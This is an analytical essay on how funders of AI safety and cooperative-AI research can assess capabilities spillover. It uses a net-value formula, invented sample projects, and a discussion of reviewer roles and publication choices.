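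The completed examples show how much the boxes leave to judgement. One is for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with labels for the morality of players' actions. To save time, the researchers had modified a software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that this contributes to general capabilities research, and efficiency is on their list of general goals. They still leave the box empty, because other tools already offered similar speedups and "the marginal impact was low".

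They do the same in two other examples. They say that a method for improving anomaly detectors might help developers choose better training examples, but that there has been little crossover so far. A method related to training image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures improved language models, but other people did that work.

Each excuse is reasonable, but they rest on different grounds (what others had already done, the track record, and where one paper ends and the next begins), and all three lead to an empty box. Hendrycks and Mazeika also helped write the Jiminy Cricket and anomaly detection papers, so in those cases they were assessing their own work.

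### What funders ask

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* are impact, feasibility, neglectedness, risk and cost-effectiveness. Under neglectedness, reviewers consider how likely very similar work is to happen soon without the grant, and proposals with significant commercial potential tend to score worse. Under risk, they consider whether a project might contribute to more dangerous systems and whether the applicants are managing that risk properly. A reviewer who thinks that more capable AI is more dangerous would count spillover as a risk, but another could read the criterion as covering only harmful uses, such as deception.

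The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) marks down commercially valuable research because it can usually find other funding. This probably also screens out a good deal of spillover, because companies pay for general skills. The same call gives lower priority to settings where all the agents share a goal, because the Foundation thinks the most important cooperation failures happen between agents with different objectives. This also steers its money away from teamwork among one company's agents.

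The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, doesn't list risk among its selection considerations. The considerations include "philanthropic fit", which means a clear market, coordination or incentive failure that makes a commercial solution unlikely. The call is for a fund of up to $10 million, which the Foundation announced in June with Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, with support from Google's charitable arm.

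Schmidt Sciences' call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, includes a safeguard against spillover in its list of excluded topics. The funders won't support work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, "including their general cooperative capabilities", unless it has a clear safety motivation. They will reject a project if its main contribution is a system that performs better at some task and the safety analysis is an afterthought, however the applicants describe it.

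This rule excludes many of the projects that critics worry about, but it applies only to a project's aims, so it can miss spillover that arises as a side effect. For example, a team that wants to detect collusion might need a much faster way to run thousands of agents, and that tool could be useful to any developer. The project's aim would pass, so the funders would have to ask about the tool separately, as in the second question on the risk sheet.

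### The missing number

Neither the sheet nor the criteria include a way to combine the answers. A simple calculation can do it:

net value = *B* × (1 − *b*) − *S* × (1 − *s*)

*B* is the project's benefit to cooperation and *S* is the harm from its spillover. The chances that the benefit and the spillover would have happened without the project are *b* and *s*, respectively. *B* and *S* are in the same units, so the assessor must already have decided how harmful faster general progress is.

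Here is an invented case:

| | Size | Chance of happening anyway | What the project is responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 3 | 70% | 0.9 |
| Spillover, first estimate | 5 | 90% | 0.5 |
| Spillover, second estimate | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |

With the first estimate, the net value is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so the project is worth funding even though its spillover is larger than its benefit. With the second, the net value is 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6. The project stops being worth funding when *s* falls below 82%.

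An assessor could easily make an error of that size without noticing. Doubling *S* from 5 to 10 would also be enough to reject the project, but a training experiment might reveal a mistake that large. Lowering *s* from 90% to 80% has exactly the same effect, because it doubles the share of the spillover that the project is responsible for, and hardly anyone can tell a 90% chance from an 80% chance when guessing what other laboratories will do.

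Estimating the project's lead over others in months may help. Suppose a discovery's effects build up evenly over five years and somebody else would certainly have made it later. If others were six months behind, the project is responsible for a tenth of the spillover, which gives the first estimate in the table. If they were a year behind, it is responsible for a fifth, and the net value is −0.1.

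*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a forum post from around the time of the debate over releasing GPT-2, describes a rough consensus that safety researchers needn't worry much about advancing capabilities. In its view, the best argument for this is that someone else would probably do the same work within about six months. The post mostly agrees, but adds that nobody seemed to have examined the question systematically.

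The "anyway" argument can't justify a project whose spillover is larger than its benefit if both come from one discovery and nobody could get either without it. In that situation *b* and *s* are equal, and the net value is (*B* − *S*) × (1 − *b*). In the invented case that is −2 × (1 − *b*), which is negative unless the discovery was certain to happen anyway. So an applicant who says that the general gain was coming anyway but the cooperative gain wasn't should be able to name another route to the general gain.

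Hendrycks and Mazeika would probably reject the project in the table either way, since they advise safety researchers who want to be more cautious to avoid spillover altogether. One of their arguments is that general capabilities are "obviously not neglected", so safety researchers can leave that work to others and use the results later. This is a good reason not to pursue general capabilities on purpose. But if so many people are working on them, others would have made most of the same advances anyway, which makes accidental spillover less harmful.

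### Five sample projects

The projects below are invented, one for each line of work, and the answers are rough judgements.

| Sample project | Does it advance general tasks or goals? | Does it fit the 2026 call? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game training:** teach a language model to bargain through self-play | Yes, planning at least | No, if the main result is a better bargainer | Whether companies can get the same general gain from mathematics and code |
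| **Benchmark:** a marketplace where agents with different owners trade, using realistic tools | Perhaps, if developers train on it | Yes | Whether it offers developers something they can't easily build |
| **Disposition:** train agents to return help, then test them in large groups | Not directly | Yes, because it tests whole groups | Whether the training technique has other uses |
| **Infrastructure:** add dispute resolution and rollbacks to an existing payment protocol | No | Yes | How many more agents companies would deploy |
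| **Theory:** prove when safe Pareto improvements exist for players who hide information | No | Only with a plausible path to real systems | Whether anyone will use the result |

The game-training project does worst on the risk sheet. Hendrycks and Mazeika count game scores as a measure of general capability, and the applicants would also have to tick the box for general goals. A funder might still accept the project if *s* is close to 100%, which is more plausible for simple games than for complex ones. The applicants should also show that the model will cooperate with partners it hasn't met. If it only becomes a tougher bargainer, *B* is close to zero and even a little spillover is too much.

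The benchmark is a harder case because the funders want it. They call for testbeds in which frontier agents interact over long periods with realistic tools, memory and economic constraints, and those features would also make a testbed good for training agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* (2025) requires applicants to explain why AI progress won't quickly push scores to the maximum, and suggests a sliding scale of difficulty. This is sensible for measurement, but developers also want steadily harder tasks for training. The guidelines cover exploitability, co-players and the choice of metrics, but not whether anyone might train on the benchmark.

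A funder could fix this by also asking what a company would gain from using the project as a training environment. To help estimate *b*, applicants could also score existing models on a few pilot tasks and check, as *Safetywashing* does, whether the scores simply follow general capability.

The sheet's wording can be misleading for the disposition project. It lists helpfulness among the general goals, but there the word means something like usefulness to the person giving the instructions. An agent that has learned to work out what a stranger wants is probably more useful in that sense, but one that has learned to return a favour isn't, so the applicants should say which they intend to train. They should also list the software and training techniques they expect to develop, since Jiminy Cricket's spillover came from its tools.

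The infrastructure project leaves the model unchanged, but the second question on the sheet still applies because it covers anything that brings existential risks closer, which rapid deployment might do. The list of general goals also helps separate good infrastructure projects from doubtful ones. For example, a protocol that connects agents to more websites would advance internet access, which is on the list, while a way to reverse a fraudulent sale wouldn't.

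Theoretical projects do well on every question about spillover but poorly on the others. The sheet has a box for findings that rest on strong theoretical assumptions, and the 2026 funders exclude simple game-theoretic settings unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. In the calculation, *S* is almost zero for these projects, so the result depends on whether anyone will build the idea into a system. The funders' preference for realistic agents makes useful results more likely, but it also moves their money towards projects where spillover is possible.

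### Who should do the assessing

Applicants understand their own methods best, but they also want the funding. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* raises the concern that safety researchers' relaxed attitude might come from motivated reasoning and groupthink, and suggests that one to four people spend up to two years working out practical guidelines.

The author's evidence for the relaxed view was that whenever they passed up an ambitious capabilities project, they saw someone else do it soon afterwards. This helps estimate *s* somewhat, but it relies on one person's memory, and the ideas that tempt a researcher are likely to be in areas where many others are working.

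Funders could collect much better evidence from the proposals they reject. A year or two after each round, they could check how many of the rejected projects had been done by another group, or by the same applicants with other money. If most had, the funder could use a high *b* and *s* for similar proposals in the next round. Rejected projects are probably weaker than funded ones on average, so the rate would need some adjustment. The adjusted rate would still be better than a guess, and the Cooperative AI Foundation describes this kind of neglectedness as "often hard to evaluate".

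Outside reviewers have less at stake than applicants, but they have little information. In the 2025 round, applicants first sent in a proposal of no more than two pages, and the Foundation's median grant was close to £150,000, which is too small to justify a long study of every project. The Foundation did say that external reviewers would play an important role when its own advisers or affiliates applied. At little expense, it could also have a reviewer who trains large models answer the second question on the risk sheet without seeing the applicants' answer. If the reviewer thinks of a serious route to spillover that the applicants missed, the funder learns something about both the project and the applicants.

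Researchers at AI companies are best placed to know whether the industry already uses a method, but they may not be free to say so, and their employers could benefit from the spillover. The Cooperative AI Foundation's links to these companies give it access to knowledge that most charities lack. Two of its five listed trustees, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, work at Google DeepMind, which is also a partner in the 2026 call, and the Foundation's advisers include researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. To limit the conflict of interest, the Foundation could ask company researchers only factual questions, such as whether a technique is already in common use, and let others decide what to do with the answers.

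Funders can also assess some spillover after the work has started. Schmidt Sciences usually pays for large projects one year at a time, depending on progress. A funder with that arrangement could ask a game-training team to report general-ability scores after the first year, and make the second year's funding depend on those scores.

### What to publish

A funder can also change a project's spillover by changing what the researchers publish. In the invented case, suppose withholding the training method would cut the spillover from 5 to 2.5, but would also cut the benefit from 3 to 2, because fewer people could make their agents more cooperative.

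| Chance that the spillover was coming anyway | Net value if they publish everything | Net value if they withhold the method |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.4 | +0.35 |
| 50% | −1.6 | −0.65 |

If the spillover was very likely to happen anyway, secrecy does slightly more harm than good. If it wasn't, secrecy helps a good deal, but the project's harms would still outweigh its benefits, so the funder should turn it down.

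The forum post applies similar reasoning to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that had begun to keep some of its research secret. The author thought MIRI had a reasonable case for secrecy because it worked outside the mainstream, where other people were presumably less likely to find the same ideas. Most cooperation research that uses language models is well inside the mainstream, so its case for secrecy is usually weaker. The author also thought MIRI might do well to publish some unusual ideas even if they advanced capabilities, because it had little standing among machine learning researchers, whose opinions would affect policy.

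Researchers can often release some parts of a project without others. The Jiminy Cricket team could have released its games and moral labels without the faster text-generation code, since people didn't need that code to use the games. A team that trains agents to return help could likewise publish the tests and the trained agents' behaviour, and describe any general speedup only briefly. Leaving out the details would make the training harder to reproduce, so it makes sense only when the speedup is new and substantial.

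These decisions belong in the grant agreement. Researchers need publications for their careers, and under the 2026 call they will normally keep the rights to what they produce, so a funder that waits until the results are in will have little say over what they release.
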